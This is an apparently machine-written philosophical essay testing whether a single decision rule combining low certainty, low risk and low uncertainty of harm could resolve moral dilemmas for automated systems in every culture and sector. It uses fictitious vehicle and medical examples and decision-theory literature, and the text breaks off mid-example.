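# Can one ethical decision rule be valid in every culture, sector and country?

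## The claim and the argument behind it

Machine ethics is the study of how to make automated systems take moral considerations into account when they choose. Moral dilemmas, in which every available option breaks some moral requirement or harms someone, are among the hardest cases. One simple proposal is for the machine to prefer, roughly, the option that is least likely to harm anyone (low certainty), carries the least expected harm (low risk) and has the best-known odds (low uncertainty). The proposal is ambitious because these three criteria are meant to hold in every culture, sector and country, so the same rule could run in a car in Jakarta, a hospital in Toronto and a court in Warsaw.

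About a dozen searches of the web and preprint archives, using several wordings and once in Spanish, found no publication that states these criteria as one rule. The claim therefore has no known author, and it is fair to treat it as a proposal to test.

Related proposals are easier to find. Węgrzyn, in *Towards Improving the Decision-Making Process of Artificial Intelligence Devices*, suggests settling dilemmas with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *ff4ERA* (2025) combines fuzzy logic with numerical "certainty factors" to score each type of ethical risk, so that a machine can choose an action with acceptable risk. The Markkula Center's *Six Approaches to Making Ethical Decisions in Cases of Uncertainty and Risk* is a guide to similar problems for human decision-makers. All three are more modest about scope. Węgrzyn denies that any moral theory yields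 an ethical choice in every situation, *ff4ERA* assumes that morality depends on context, and the Markkula Center warns that tolerance of risk can vary a lot between cultures.

Designers of earlier machine ethics systems mostly took for granted the universal scope that the three-criteria proposal states openly. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of systems that researchers had built or designed, found that the field concentrated on a single, universal and objective moral agent. Hardly any of the systems had a setting for cultural influences or a society's preferences.

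### A vehicle that cannot avoid every collision

In a hypothetical case, an automated vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h down a narrow street when a cyclist falls in front of it, so close that it may not stop in time. It can brake and either stay in its lane, swerve into the oncoming lane, where a car is approaching, or swerve onto the pavement, where a parked van blocks its sensors. Each option puts somebody in danger. The figures below are fictitious, and severity runs from 0 (no injury) to 100 (a death).

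| Option | Probability of injuring someone | Severity | Risk | Plausible range of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.6 | 80 | 48 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

Risk is probability multiplied by severity, so for braking it is 0.5 × 40 = 20. The range in the last column represents uncertainty. Engineers know braking distances well, but nobody knows who is behind the van. This is an easy case because braking in lane is lowest on all three criteria, so the vehicle brakes. The software does not use the cyclist's age or whose fault the fall was.

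This differs from the usual picture of machine ethics. Much press coverage of automated vehicles has borrowed the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Both outcomes are known in advance. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, worried that the whole field would suffer if the public came to see the trolley problem as its only concern, and offered examples involving crash risk and uncertainty instead. His alternative, risk management, is similar in approach to the low-risk criterion.

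Engineers have since partly adopted this approach. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that recent motion planners, the software that selects a vehicle's path, focus on minimising risk. Most of them count risk only from the vehicle's own point of view or treat it as the same for every road user. The table above is broader because it counts injury to anyone.

### Dilemmas, rules and automated resolution

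A decision rule is a procedure that takes a description of the options and returns the one to choose. The table is a decision rule when combined with the instruction to take the option with the lowest scores. In automated resolution, a machine applies the rule to a dilemma and acts on the result without a person deciding the case.

Much work in machine ethics does not take that step. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents an algorithm that advises on moral dilemmas in medical institutions but leaves the decision to the staff. In MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*, the AI researcher Peter Eckersley proposes that a medical system offer three treatments, one that maximises the patient's life span, one that minimises suffering and one that minimises cost, and then "hand the dilemma back to the humans". Tassella, Chaput and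 Guillermin (2023) go further in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, saying that pure automation is "not a viable option" for dilemmas.

The case for automated resolution is strongest when there is no time to ask a person what to do. A vehicle half a second from a collision, for example, cannot consult its passenger. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, point out that autonomous agents often act on their decisions under non-ideal conditions, at significant moral risk and with direct effects on people's well-being.

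"Moral dilemma" has stricter definitions than the broad one above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines the core of a dilemma as a conflict in which an agent ought to do each of two actions, can do either, and cannot do both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. This conflict is not a genuine dilemma, because preventing harm matters more than returning the weapon on time. Węgrzyn's definition is stricter still, with seven conditions, including that no option ranks above another and that every choice, even refusing to choose, has immoral consequences.

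Tassella and colleagues define a dilemma in a way that a machine could compute. Their system learns how well each action serves each moral value and divides that score by the best attainable. The user sets a threshold for each value. An action is acceptable if all its ratios reach their thresholds, and a situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable. Suppose the best action scores 8.5 out of 10 on one value and 8 out of 10 on another. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.75, the action is acceptable and the user faces no dilemma. If the user raises the second threshold to 0.85, the same situation becomes a dilemma. The researchers intend this because it keeps the user involved. For a rule meant to apply worldwide, the broad definition is safer because it does not make the existence of a dilemma depend on anyone's settings.

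### Dilemmas with a best answer and dilemmas without one

In some dilemmas, one option is better but it is hard to find out which. Philosophers call these epistemic conflicts, and Węgrzyn classes them as solvable. In ontological, or unsolvable, conflicts, no option is better, and more information would not change that.

People disagree about the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student. His brother has died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wants to join the forces fighting Germany, but his mother lives with him and he is her one consolation. Some think his only problem is that he doesn't know the consequences. He ought to go if he knew he would make a difference to the war, and stay if he knew he would not. On that reading, the three criteria could help him decide, because his leaving is almost certain to hurt his mother, while the harm from his staying depends on a contribution to the war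 that may never amount to much. Others think his obligations to his mother and to the fight against Germany are equally strong, whatever he learns about the odds.

The standard example of an unsolvable dilemma comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will die. On the three criteria, the certainty of harm is 1 whatever she does, and there is no uncertainty if the guard means what he says. The risk, counted in deaths, is one if she chooses and two if she refuses. So the criteria rule out refusing but give her no basis for choosing between the children.

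Philosophers have long disputed whether any moral dilemma is truly unsolvable. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would allow no such dilemmas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a short argument for their view. The argument starts with a person who ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. It then adds two principles, that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both together, and that "ought" implies "can". It follows that she ought to do both A and B, and therefore that she can, which contradicts the starting point. Those who deny that such dilemmas exist conclude that the starting point is impossible, while those who accept them reject one of the two principles.

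Defenders also appeal to guilt. Sophie will feel guilty whichever child she saves, we would think less of her if she did not, and guilt seems fitting only for someone who has done wrong. Opponents answer that regret is the fitting response, and it does not require wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a leg with too little anaesthetic deeply regrets the pain but has still done the right thing. On their view, Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, much as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving either. Some philosophers find this either-or answer more convincing when two duties to help conflict than when every option is forbidden, and the vehicle's situation looks more like the second case.

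An automated rule could operate without settling this dispute, but the dispute affects what "resolution" can mean. Węgrzyn observes that once the options stand in a hierarchy, one of them is morally inferior, and the situation no longer fits the strict definition of a dilemma. So when the three criteria put one option first, either the dilemma had a best answer and the rule may have found it, or it had none and the rule has picked an option without showing that it is morally better. A vehicle needs a selection in both cases, but the selection could be called correct only if the dilemma had a best answer.

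### The argument in four premises

Since nobody has published a defence of the proposal, the strongest case for it has to be a reconstruction. It could run like this:

1. The three criteria together pick out one option.
2. Applying them needs no moral assumption that differs between societies.
3. People everywhere prefer options that are lower on them.
4. What settles a dilemma in one sector settles it in the others.

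If all four are true, a machine that chooses by the three criteria will always reach an answer, will do so without favoring any culture, will act in a way that people accept, and can use the same method in different fields.

The rule must select one option because people want a moral theory to tell them what to do. Philosophers call a theory uniquely action-guiding if it never recommends actions that exclude each other and always recommends something. Ross saw early on the problem with trying to meet this standard by ranking moral principles and following the higher one. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but it may not when the harm is slight and the promise is important. The same is true of most other pairs of principles. The three criteria instead rank options, using scores that a machine can compare. A defender can even accommodate Sophie's case by saying that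 when two options tie on everything, either will do.

The defender can argue that the rule is neutral between societies because its inputs, such as braking distance, speed at impact and injury statistics, are matters of fact, and the physics of a crash is the same in Seoul and São Paulo. The rule does not use age, sex, rank or religion. In one example from Tassella and colleagues, by contrast, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and must either stop to call for help or hurry on. Her choice depends on how she orders her values, and they hold that in everyday decisions like hers this ordering is ultimately up to the person. A rule that needed no such ordering would avoid disagreement over it. If the rule did need one, each society would have to supply its own, and the same software would contain many different rules.

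The premise about preferences is the most immediately appealing. It is hard to imagine anyone who, all else equal, would want a harm to be more likely, more serious or harder to predict. Official guidance also gives the premise some support. Among the documents that Węgrzyn reviews, the South Korean Robot Ethics Charter tells manufacturers to minimise the risk of death or injury to users, the German ethics commission on automated driving (2017) wants technology that decides with the least possible risk to humans, and the British standard BS 8611 (2016) extends the risk assessment of machines to "ethical harm". These documents come from three countries with different legal and philosophical traditions, but they mostly concern risk, so they are weaker evidence about the other two criteria. The premise is also about acceptance, and a moral universalist, who thinks that some moral truths hold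 for everyone whatever their society believes, would also want to know whether the accepted answer is right.

The defender thinks that dilemmas in every sector share a structure, even when they are described in different terms. Each involves options, people whom each option may hurt, and odds. In the MIT Technology Review article, for example, Eckersley applies one method both to an algorithm that is unsure how to rank friendly soldiers, friendly civilians and enemy soldiers, and to the choice between medical treatments. But the premise requires much more than a common technique. A defence lawyer whose client has lied under oath owes the client confidentiality and owes the court candour. If the premise is true, the procedure that made the vehicle brake will also determine whether she should speak, once somebody has estimated how likely and how grave the harm would be on each side.

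One practical motive for the argument is that products cross borders. Esposito (2019), in a commentary for Project Syndicate, imagines a car built to Chinese factory standards and driven in the United States, heading for an unavoidable collision with an American-made car. Esposito asks whose system should prevail if the two drivers have different ethical preferences. The commentary argues that firms have no right to design rival ethical frameworks, and that such decisions are better "settled uniformly, and as democratically as possible".

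Users also have an interest in a common rule. Węgrzyn counts predictability among the design requirements that arise once machines take on social roles, and a driver who crosses a border would presumably like the car to behave the same way on both sides. A manufacturer would rather certify one rule than dozens. All of this favours having some common rule, but it would favour a bad one just as much, so the case for these three criteria in particular depends on the premises.

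## What low certainty, low risk and low uncertainty mean

The first premise of the argument for the proposal is that the three criteria together pick out one option. They did in the cyclist's case, because braking in lane was lowest on all three. Whether they do so in general depends on what they measure. Their names come from decision theory, the study of how to choose between options whose results may be in doubt. In decision theory, certainty, risk and uncertainty are states of knowledge, and there is no rule that they should be kept low.

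### Three states of knowledge

The economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group, as with most judgements about how a business venture will turn out. Knight held that a measurable uncertainty is in effect not an uncertainty, because people can treat the losses as a fairly predictable cost, as an insurer with ten thousand policies does. The owner of a one-off venture cannot treat losses this way.

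Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* made it standard to classify decisions as made under certainty, risk or uncertainty. Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) quotes their definitions. Under certainty, each action always leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities, as in a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Certainty is a limiting case of risk in which every probability is 0 or 1.

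Hansson adds that many decisions, perhaps most, fall between the last two. When he left home one morning without an umbrella, he did not know the probability of rain, but he knew it was more than 5% and less than 99%. He therefore uses "uncertainty" for partial knowledge of the probabilities and "ignorance" for none. The ranges in the cyclist table represent partial knowledge.

### Ellsberg's urns

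Knight thought that the distinction between risk and uncertainty made no difference to how people act in a single, isolated case. He reasoned that someone betting on an urn with an unknown proportion of red and black balls would have to suppose that the chances were equal. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not behave this way.

One of his examples has two urns with 100 balls each. The first holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the second holds exactly 50 of each. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather bet on the second urn than the first, whether they are betting on red or on black. No probability of drawing red from the first urn can explain both preferences. Preferring the second urn for red implies that the chance of red in the first is below 0.5. Preferring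 it for black implies that the chance of black in the first is below 0.5, so the chance of red is above 0.5.

In the other example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People very commonly prefer a $100 bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same under both bets. Under the sure-thing principle, an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

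Ellsberg based this on informal questioning, not a controlled experiment, though he cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman as strong support. He also found that some people kept to their choices after he showed them the conflict, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms the choices violate.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about a third thing besides how good the outcomes are and how likely they are, namely how much they trust their information about the likelihoods. He called a lack of such trust ambiguity and suggested a formula for its effect. For each option, take the expected payoff on the best estimate of the probabilities (est) and the lowest expected payoff on any reasonable estimate (min). Then choose the option with the highest value of

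ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × min

where ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose winning is worth 6 and ρ is 1/4. A bet on red has an expected payoff of 2 on any estimate, so it scores 2. A bet on black also has a best estimate of 2, but there may be no black balls, so it scores 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.5. If a sample from the urn raises ρ to 3/4, black scores 1.5, and the gap nearly closes.

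This is the best evidence that low uncertainty should be included alongside low risk. Hansson quotes an older argument for the same view from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that we need two numbers to express a state of belief, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge it is based on.

The way Ellsberg's respondents treated ambiguity fits the proposal less well. Many still preferred the known urn when it held only 49 winning balls out of 100, but they switched once its odds got bad enough. They were trading ambiguity against expected payoff, whereas the three-criteria proposal sets no rate of exchange between the two. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. All the respondents were betting for their own gain, so their choices may be a poor guide to how a machine should treat harm to other people.

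Ellsberg also imagined a defender of Savage's axioms objecting that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. He declined to say who was right, but he pointed out that his formula favours familiar courses of action, sometimes even high-risk ones, because their odds are better known. Doctors who followed it might keep prescribing an old drug with well-documented side effects when a new one was probably safer.

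### A contradiction and three ways around it

In their textbook senses, "low certainty" and "low uncertainty" contradict each other. If c is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the chooser knows what an option will lead to, low certainty means a low c and low uncertainty means a low 1 − c. An option that does better on one therefore does worse on the other by the same amount. Risk in the textbook sense can't be low, because it has no degrees: a choice either is or is not made under risk.

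The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows the problem with a rule favouring options with unpredictable results. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and she cannot tell which is which. Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, but the rule would favour B or C.

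The proposal needs a more charitable reading, and there are at least three. The one used for the cyclist takes low certainty to mean a low probability of harm, low risk to mean low expected harm, and low uncertainty to mean precise probabilities. This removes the contradiction between low certainty and low uncertainty, because a harm can be improbable and still have a precisely estimated probability. For example, any particular number on a fair roulette wheel is unlikely to come up, but its probability is known exactly.

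Alternatively, the three terms could name three situations, each with its own rule. The machine would choose the least harmful option under certainty, the option with the lowest expected harm under risk, and the option recommended by some cautious rule under uncertainty. This reading is closest to the textbooks, but it does not specify the cautious rule. Hansson describes five candidates for partial knowledge alone, which differ in what they recommend, and concludes that the choice between them is open to debate. He advises trying several rules and comparing the results. A human analyst can do that, but a vehicle about to crash needs one answer. It is also unclear which situation applies when the outcome of one option is certain and only rough odds are available for another.

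The third possibility is that the criteria determine when a machine may decide at all. The machine would act alone only if the chance of harm, the expected harm and the uncertainty were all below set limits, and would otherwise pass the case to a person. This is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't resolve any dilemmas. It only determines who decides, and the hard cases are the most likely to exceed the limits and go to a person.

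Somebody also has to set the limits, and Lundgren (2021) argues in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem* that this is itself an ethical question. How fast an automated vehicle should drive depends partly on how certain it must be that the vehicle will recognise a pedestrian and stop in time, and measurement can't determine what level of certainty is enough. One of his examples is a fatal crash in Arizona, in which a test vehicle's software classified a pedestrian first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a bicycle. It did not predict that she was in the vehicle's path until 1.5 seconds before the collision. Better inputs would reduce this kind of uncertainty, but Lundgren points out that collecting them usually means giving up something else, such as privacy.

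Only the first reading turns the three criteria into one rule for one choice, so it is the one that premise 1 needs.

### Three options, three winners

This invented example uses the same severity scale as the cyclist's case. Option A is sure to bruise someone. Option B has a small chance of killing someone, and option C has a larger chance of causing a minor injury such as a sprain.

| Option | Probability of harm | Severity | Expected harm | Width of the probability range |
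|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.03 to 0.05 | 100 | 3 to 5 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 |

Choosing by low certainty gives B, by low risk gives C and by low uncertainty gives A. Better data within these ranges would not change the first two results, because the ranges of probability do not overlap, and neither do the ranges of expected harm.

One way to combine the criteria is to rank the options on each and add up the ranks. A is third on certainty, second on risk and first on uncertainty. B is first, third and second, and C is second, first and third. The three options tie with a total of 6 each.

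Majority voting among the criteria does not settle the choice either. A is lower than B on risk and uncertainty, B is lower than C on certainty and uncertainty, and C is lower than A on certainty and risk. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In voting theory, this cycle is called Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century philosopher who described it.

The totals tie because the criteria conflict, not because the three options are equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it the best. But reducing the severity of A from 2 to 1.9 changes no ranks, so the totals still tie. A defender could say that any option will do when the totals tie, as with Sophie's two children, but the children were alike in every respect the rule considers, while a sure bruise and a small chance of death are not.

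Removing any one option also breaks the tie. Without B, C beats A by two criteria to one. Without C, A wins, and without A, B wins. A vehicle's choice could therefore depend on which manoeuvres its planning software happened to consider. This dependence also violates contraction consistency, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the foundations of standard decision theory. Under this principle, an option that is permissible in a larger set should remain permissible when some of the other options disappear. Here A is permissible as one of three tied options but not when C is the only alternative.

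#### What exactly is being measured

The three winners depend on definitions that the proposal leaves open. The table measures uncertainty by the width of the probability range, but a defender might prefer the width of the range of expected harm, which is 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. C then moves up to second on uncertainty and B drops to third. The rank totals become 6 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and C beats both A and B on two of the three criteria. The choice of unit alone therefore breaks the deadlock. That choice may be a good one, but someone has to make it before the rule gives an answer, and it will not help in every case.

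"Certainty of harm" is just as open to interpretation. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman can fix it at once, with a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion, or the factory can release the gas, which exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 chance of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the factory releases the gas. If the neighbours' deaths are independent, the chance that at least one dies is above 99.99%. So the repairman goes in if "certainty" means the probability that someone dies. If it means the probability for the person most at risk, the factory releases the gas, because 0.001 is much lower than 0.9. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send the repairman, on the ground that it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

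#### When low certainty and low risk disagree

Risk already includes probability, so low certainty counts the probability of harm a second time. This makes no difference when two options could cause equally severe harm, because the option less likely to cause harm also has the lower expected harm. The two criteria can rank options differently only when the severities differ. If option X is less likely to do harm than Y but has the higher expected harm, X's harm must be more severe than Y's by a factor larger than the ratio of Y's probability to X's. So whenever the machine follows low certainty instead of low risk, it accepts a less likely but more severe harm, as with B in the table.

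Jill's case shows how bad this can be. The encyclopedia gives a perfect cure a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100. If harm is the shortfall from a perfect cure, drug A causes a certain harm of 10, while B and C each have a 0.5 chance of a harm of 200, or an expected harm of 100. Following low certainty, she would gamble with the patient's life to avoid a sure but trivial shortfall. One could reply that a partial cure is no harm compared with no treatment. Drug A then wins easily, but that result depends on choosing no treatment as the baseline.

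There is still an argument for low certainty. Many people think it is worse to sacrifice someone knowingly than to expose people to a small chance of the same harm, and the repairman's case draws on that view. But the view is about rights and fairness, and other people reject it. It also seems to concern each individual's chance of being harmed, not the chance that somebody will be.

### Expected harm, maximin and minimax regret

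Decision theorists have their own rules for these problems, and a defender might borrow one. A state, in these rules, is one way things could turn out that is beyond the chooser's control. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and let h(a, s) be the harm that option a does in that state.

The expected harm of an option is the sum, over all states, of

p(s) × h(a, s)

Choosing the option with the lowest expected harm is the low-risk criterion alone. Hansson's main argument for it is that chance evens out over many similar decisions. If compulsory seat belts mean 300 expected deaths a year in a region and optional ones mean 400, making them compulsory will almost surely save about 100 lives a year. The same argument applies to a rule used in millions of vehicles. Hansson also notes that when risk analysts use an objective measure of harm, an expected value that is correct for one person is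 correct for everyone. This is about as close as decision theory gets to the universal validity the proposal needs, although it assumes that everyone accepts the same severity scale.

The argument is weaker for rare or extreme events. A 0.001 chance of killing 50 people has half the expected deaths of a 0.1 chance of killing one (0.05 against 0.1), but if the choice between them will never recur, Hansson sees no compelling reason to choose by expected deaths. He also quotes a risk analyst's figures for a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people, with a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year, about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. Someone who worries about losing a city will feel that this figure does not measure their concern.

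Maximin was designed for situations in which nobody knows the probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In terms of harm, that means the lowest value of

max h(a, s), taken over all states s

In the example, the worst outcomes are 2 for A, 100 for B and 5 for C, so maximin picks A. Maximin considers only severity, which none of the three criteria does. It ignores probabilities even when there is good evidence for them, which is why Ellsberg did not use it alone. In traffic it would often produce a tie, since almost any manoeuvre could conceivably kill someone. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on.

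Minimax regret adds a comparison with what the other options would have done. The regret of an option in a given state is the difference between the harm it does and the least harm that any option would have done:

r(a, s) = h(a, s) − min h(b, s), taken over all options b

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the example this is again A, with a largest regret of 2, compared with 100 for B and 5 for C.

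The rules can come apart, however. Suppose a vehicle approaches a pedestrian who may stop or keep walking.

| Manoeuvre | Harm if he stops | Harm if he keeps walking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake violently | 10 | 10 |
| Pass in front of him | 0 | 11 |

Maximin selects braking, because its worst harm is 10, compared with 11 for passing in front. The regret rule selects passing in front, because passing does only 1 more harm than braking if the pedestrian keeps walking, while braking does 10 more than passing if he stops. Suppose the planner then finds a third manoeuvre, passing behind him, which does harm of 20 if he stops and 0 if he keeps walking. The maximum regrets become 10 for braking, 11 for passing in front and 20 for passing behind, so the regret rule now selects braking. Adding an option that the vehicle does not take has changed its choice between the other two. Ellsberg noted that people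 who decide by regret violate the assumption that options have a single, complete ordering.

The precautionary principle is another rule for uncertainty, and the one with the most influence on public policy. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Under this principle, poor information matters only when the possible harm is grave. In the example, the principle would count against B, which might kill someone, and hardly against C, whose odds are vague but whose worst result is a sprain. The low-uncertainty criterion instead ranks B above C because B's odds are better known. The precautionary principle is hard to apply to moral dilemmas, however, because when every option threatens serious harm,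 it forbids them all.

Rules that combine probabilities with caution do better in the example. Maximin expected utility, which Hansson describes, compares the worst expected values that the evidence allows. Here these are expected harms of 2 for A, 5 for B and 1.5 for C, so it picks C. Ellsberg's formula also picks C, whatever the value of ρ. Both do so because C has a lower expected harm than A even if C's true probability is at the top of its range. The vagueness of C's odds therefore cannot change which option has the lowest expected harm, but the separate low-uncertainty criterion still counts it against C. A defender would probably do best to drop low uncertainty as an independent test and count uncertainty only when it could make an option's expected harm worse than that of its rivals.

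### Repairing the rule

Someone who wants to keep all three criteria could put them in a fixed order and use the second and third only to break ties. But exact ties between measured numbers are rare, so in practice the first criterion alone would determine nearly every decision. The machine picks B if certainty comes first, C if risk comes first, and A if uncertainty comes first.

If the designer treats small differences as ties, the machine may need a further rule to determine which options go through to the next criterion. Suppose probabilities of harm within five percentage points of each other count as equal, and three options have probabilities of 10%, 14% and 18%. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third.

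The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more careful ordered rule, summarised by Hansson, that applies three tests in turn. The first keeps only options that would be best on some permissible estimate of the probabilities and some permissible measure of value, and caution about the worst case matters only in the third. If the severity scale above is the only permissible measure of value, only C passes the first test. That result is attractive, but Levi's tests differ from the three criteria, and other decision theorists have criticised them.

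The other obvious repair is to weight each criterion, add up the scores and choose the option with the lowest total. Since the criteria use different units, the designer first has to put them on a common scale, for example by giving the best option on each criterion a 0, the worst a 1, and the other a proportionate score in between. With the midpoints of the ranges, A scores 1 on certainty, 0.33 on risk and 0 on uncertainty. B scores 0, 1 and 0.1, and C scores 0.17, 0 and 1.

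| Weights on certainty, risk, uncertainty | A | B | C | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.39 | B |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.23 | C |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.52 | A |

Any of the three can win, and equal weights are not neutral either. If the designer skips the rescaling and adds the raw midpoints (probability, expected harm and width of the probability range), the totals are 3 for A, 4.06 for B and 1.4 for C, so C wins instead of B under equal weights. Expected harm dominates these totals because it runs from 0 to 100, while the other two measures run from 0 to 1.

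The most defensible repair is to restrict the rule to cases in which one option is lowest on all three criteria, as with the cyclist. The rule then needs no weights or order for the criteria, and it is hard to see why anyone who accepts the severity scale would object. How often such cases occur is an empirical question. As a rough benchmark, if the three rankings were unrelated and every order equally likely, the same one of n options would come first on all three with probability 1/n², which is 1 in 9 for three options and 1 in 25 for five. Real rankings are probably related, since probability is part of risk, so agreement could be much more common. But the restricted rule gives no answer when the criteria conflict, so it does not resolve dilemmas in general, contrary to premise 1.

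### Why an order or a set of weights is a value judgement

Two engineers could agree on every number in the table of A, B and C and still disagree about what the machine should do. One thinks that a 4% chance of killing someone is much worse than a certain bruise. The other thinks that a machine should never choose to hurt someone for certain when another option has a 96% chance of hurting nobody. More crash data would not settle this. Choosing the weights means deciding what matters, such as how much extra expected harm is worth accepting to make harm less likely.

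Decision theory cannot supply the answer by itself. Hansson explains that, on the usual view, it applies only after people have settled their ethical or political norms. Lundgren goes further and argues that risk and uncertainty raise ethical questions of their own, such as whether people have a right not to be exposed to risk and whether it matters how fairly the risk is shared. If he is right, there is already some reason to doubt premise 2, that applying the criteria needs no moral assumption that differs between societies. There would be more reason to doubt it if societies also disagreed about the severity scale.

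A defender's strongest reply is that rationality alone determines the weights. Mathematicians have proved that if choices obey certain principles, including contraction consistency and the sure-thing principle, they maximise the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much there is to be said for it. On this view, the machine should minimise expected harm, and the other two criteria are a mistake. This would give the rule an answer in most cases. But the proof does not determine what the utility function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an outcome twice as good need not have twice the utility, so the principles allow different degrees of aversion to risk. Also, Ellsberg's respondents, including Savage, rejected the sure-thing principle in the situations that the low-uncertainty criterion is for.

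The defender might instead say that any reasonable weights would do as long as everyone uses the same ones, just as a country can drive on the left or the right as long as all its drivers do the same. But nobody is worse off for driving on the left if everyone else does too, whereas the choice between A, B and C decides whether someone gets a bruise or runs a risk of being killed. The people who bear the harm under one set of weights therefore have a reason to object to it.

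Finally, a defender could accept that the weights are a value judgement but deny that this is a problem. "Needless suffering is bad" is also a value judgement, and it may well hold everywhere. A judgement about how to weigh probability, expected harm and uncertainty could also hold everywhere, and nothing in decision theory rules this out. But the defender would then have to say what the weights are and why they hold in every society, because the three criteria as stated don't cover either point.

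## What it means for a rule to be valid everywhere

Premise 2 was that applying the criteria requires no moral assumption that differs between societies. Testing this premise requires a clearer idea of what "valid everywhere" means. In *Universalism/Universalization*, Ingram describes universalisms as doctrines presented as "valid for or of everyone", and adds that universalists in moral and political philosophy have agreed on little about what is universal or in what way it is universal.

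### Four senses of "valid"

Someone who says that a decision rule is valid everywhere could mean any of four things:

- **Applicability:** people or machines everywhere can use the rule, because they can get the inputs it needs and it returns an answer.
- **Acceptance:** people in every society endorse it.
- **Correctness:** it gives the morally right answer everywhere, whether or not people endorse it.
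- **Uniformity:** it gives the same answer to the same kind of dilemma wherever that dilemma comes up.

A rule can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a vehicle that cannot avoid hitting someone always hits the taller person. A camera can measure height in any country, and the rule would give the same answer everywhere, but presumably nobody would endorse it or think it right. Similarly, the fact that the physics of a crash is the same in Seoul and São Paulo supports only a rule's applicability.

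"Choose whatever will cause the least suffering from now until the end of time" has the opposite problem, because it might be correct and widely accepted, but no vehicle could compute what it requires. "Drive on the side of the road that everyone else uses" is applicable, widely accepted and surely correct, but it requires a car to drive on the left in Tokyo and on the right in Toronto.

Acceptance and correctness are the easiest to confuse. A moral universalist will say that if slavery is wrong now, it was also wrong when most people in slave-owning societies approved of it. On this view, a rule permitting slavery was accepted in those societies but was not correct. Moral relativists, who think that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a society's or person's standards, see a smaller gap between acceptance and correctness, but they need not deny that there is one. The Stanford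 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that a relativist can allow a society to be mistaken about what its own fundamental standards imply.

Even if all four premises of the argument for the proposal are true, a defender who claims correctness needs a further argument.

### Telling a patient about a fatal illness

A doctor has to decide whether to tell a patient that their illness is fatal. Withholding the news causes less distress than telling them, but it takes away some of the patient's autonomy, here meaning control over how to spend their remaining time. The scores in this example are invented.

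| Option | Distress | Loss of autonomy | Total if autonomy counts half | Total if autonomy counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Withhold | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

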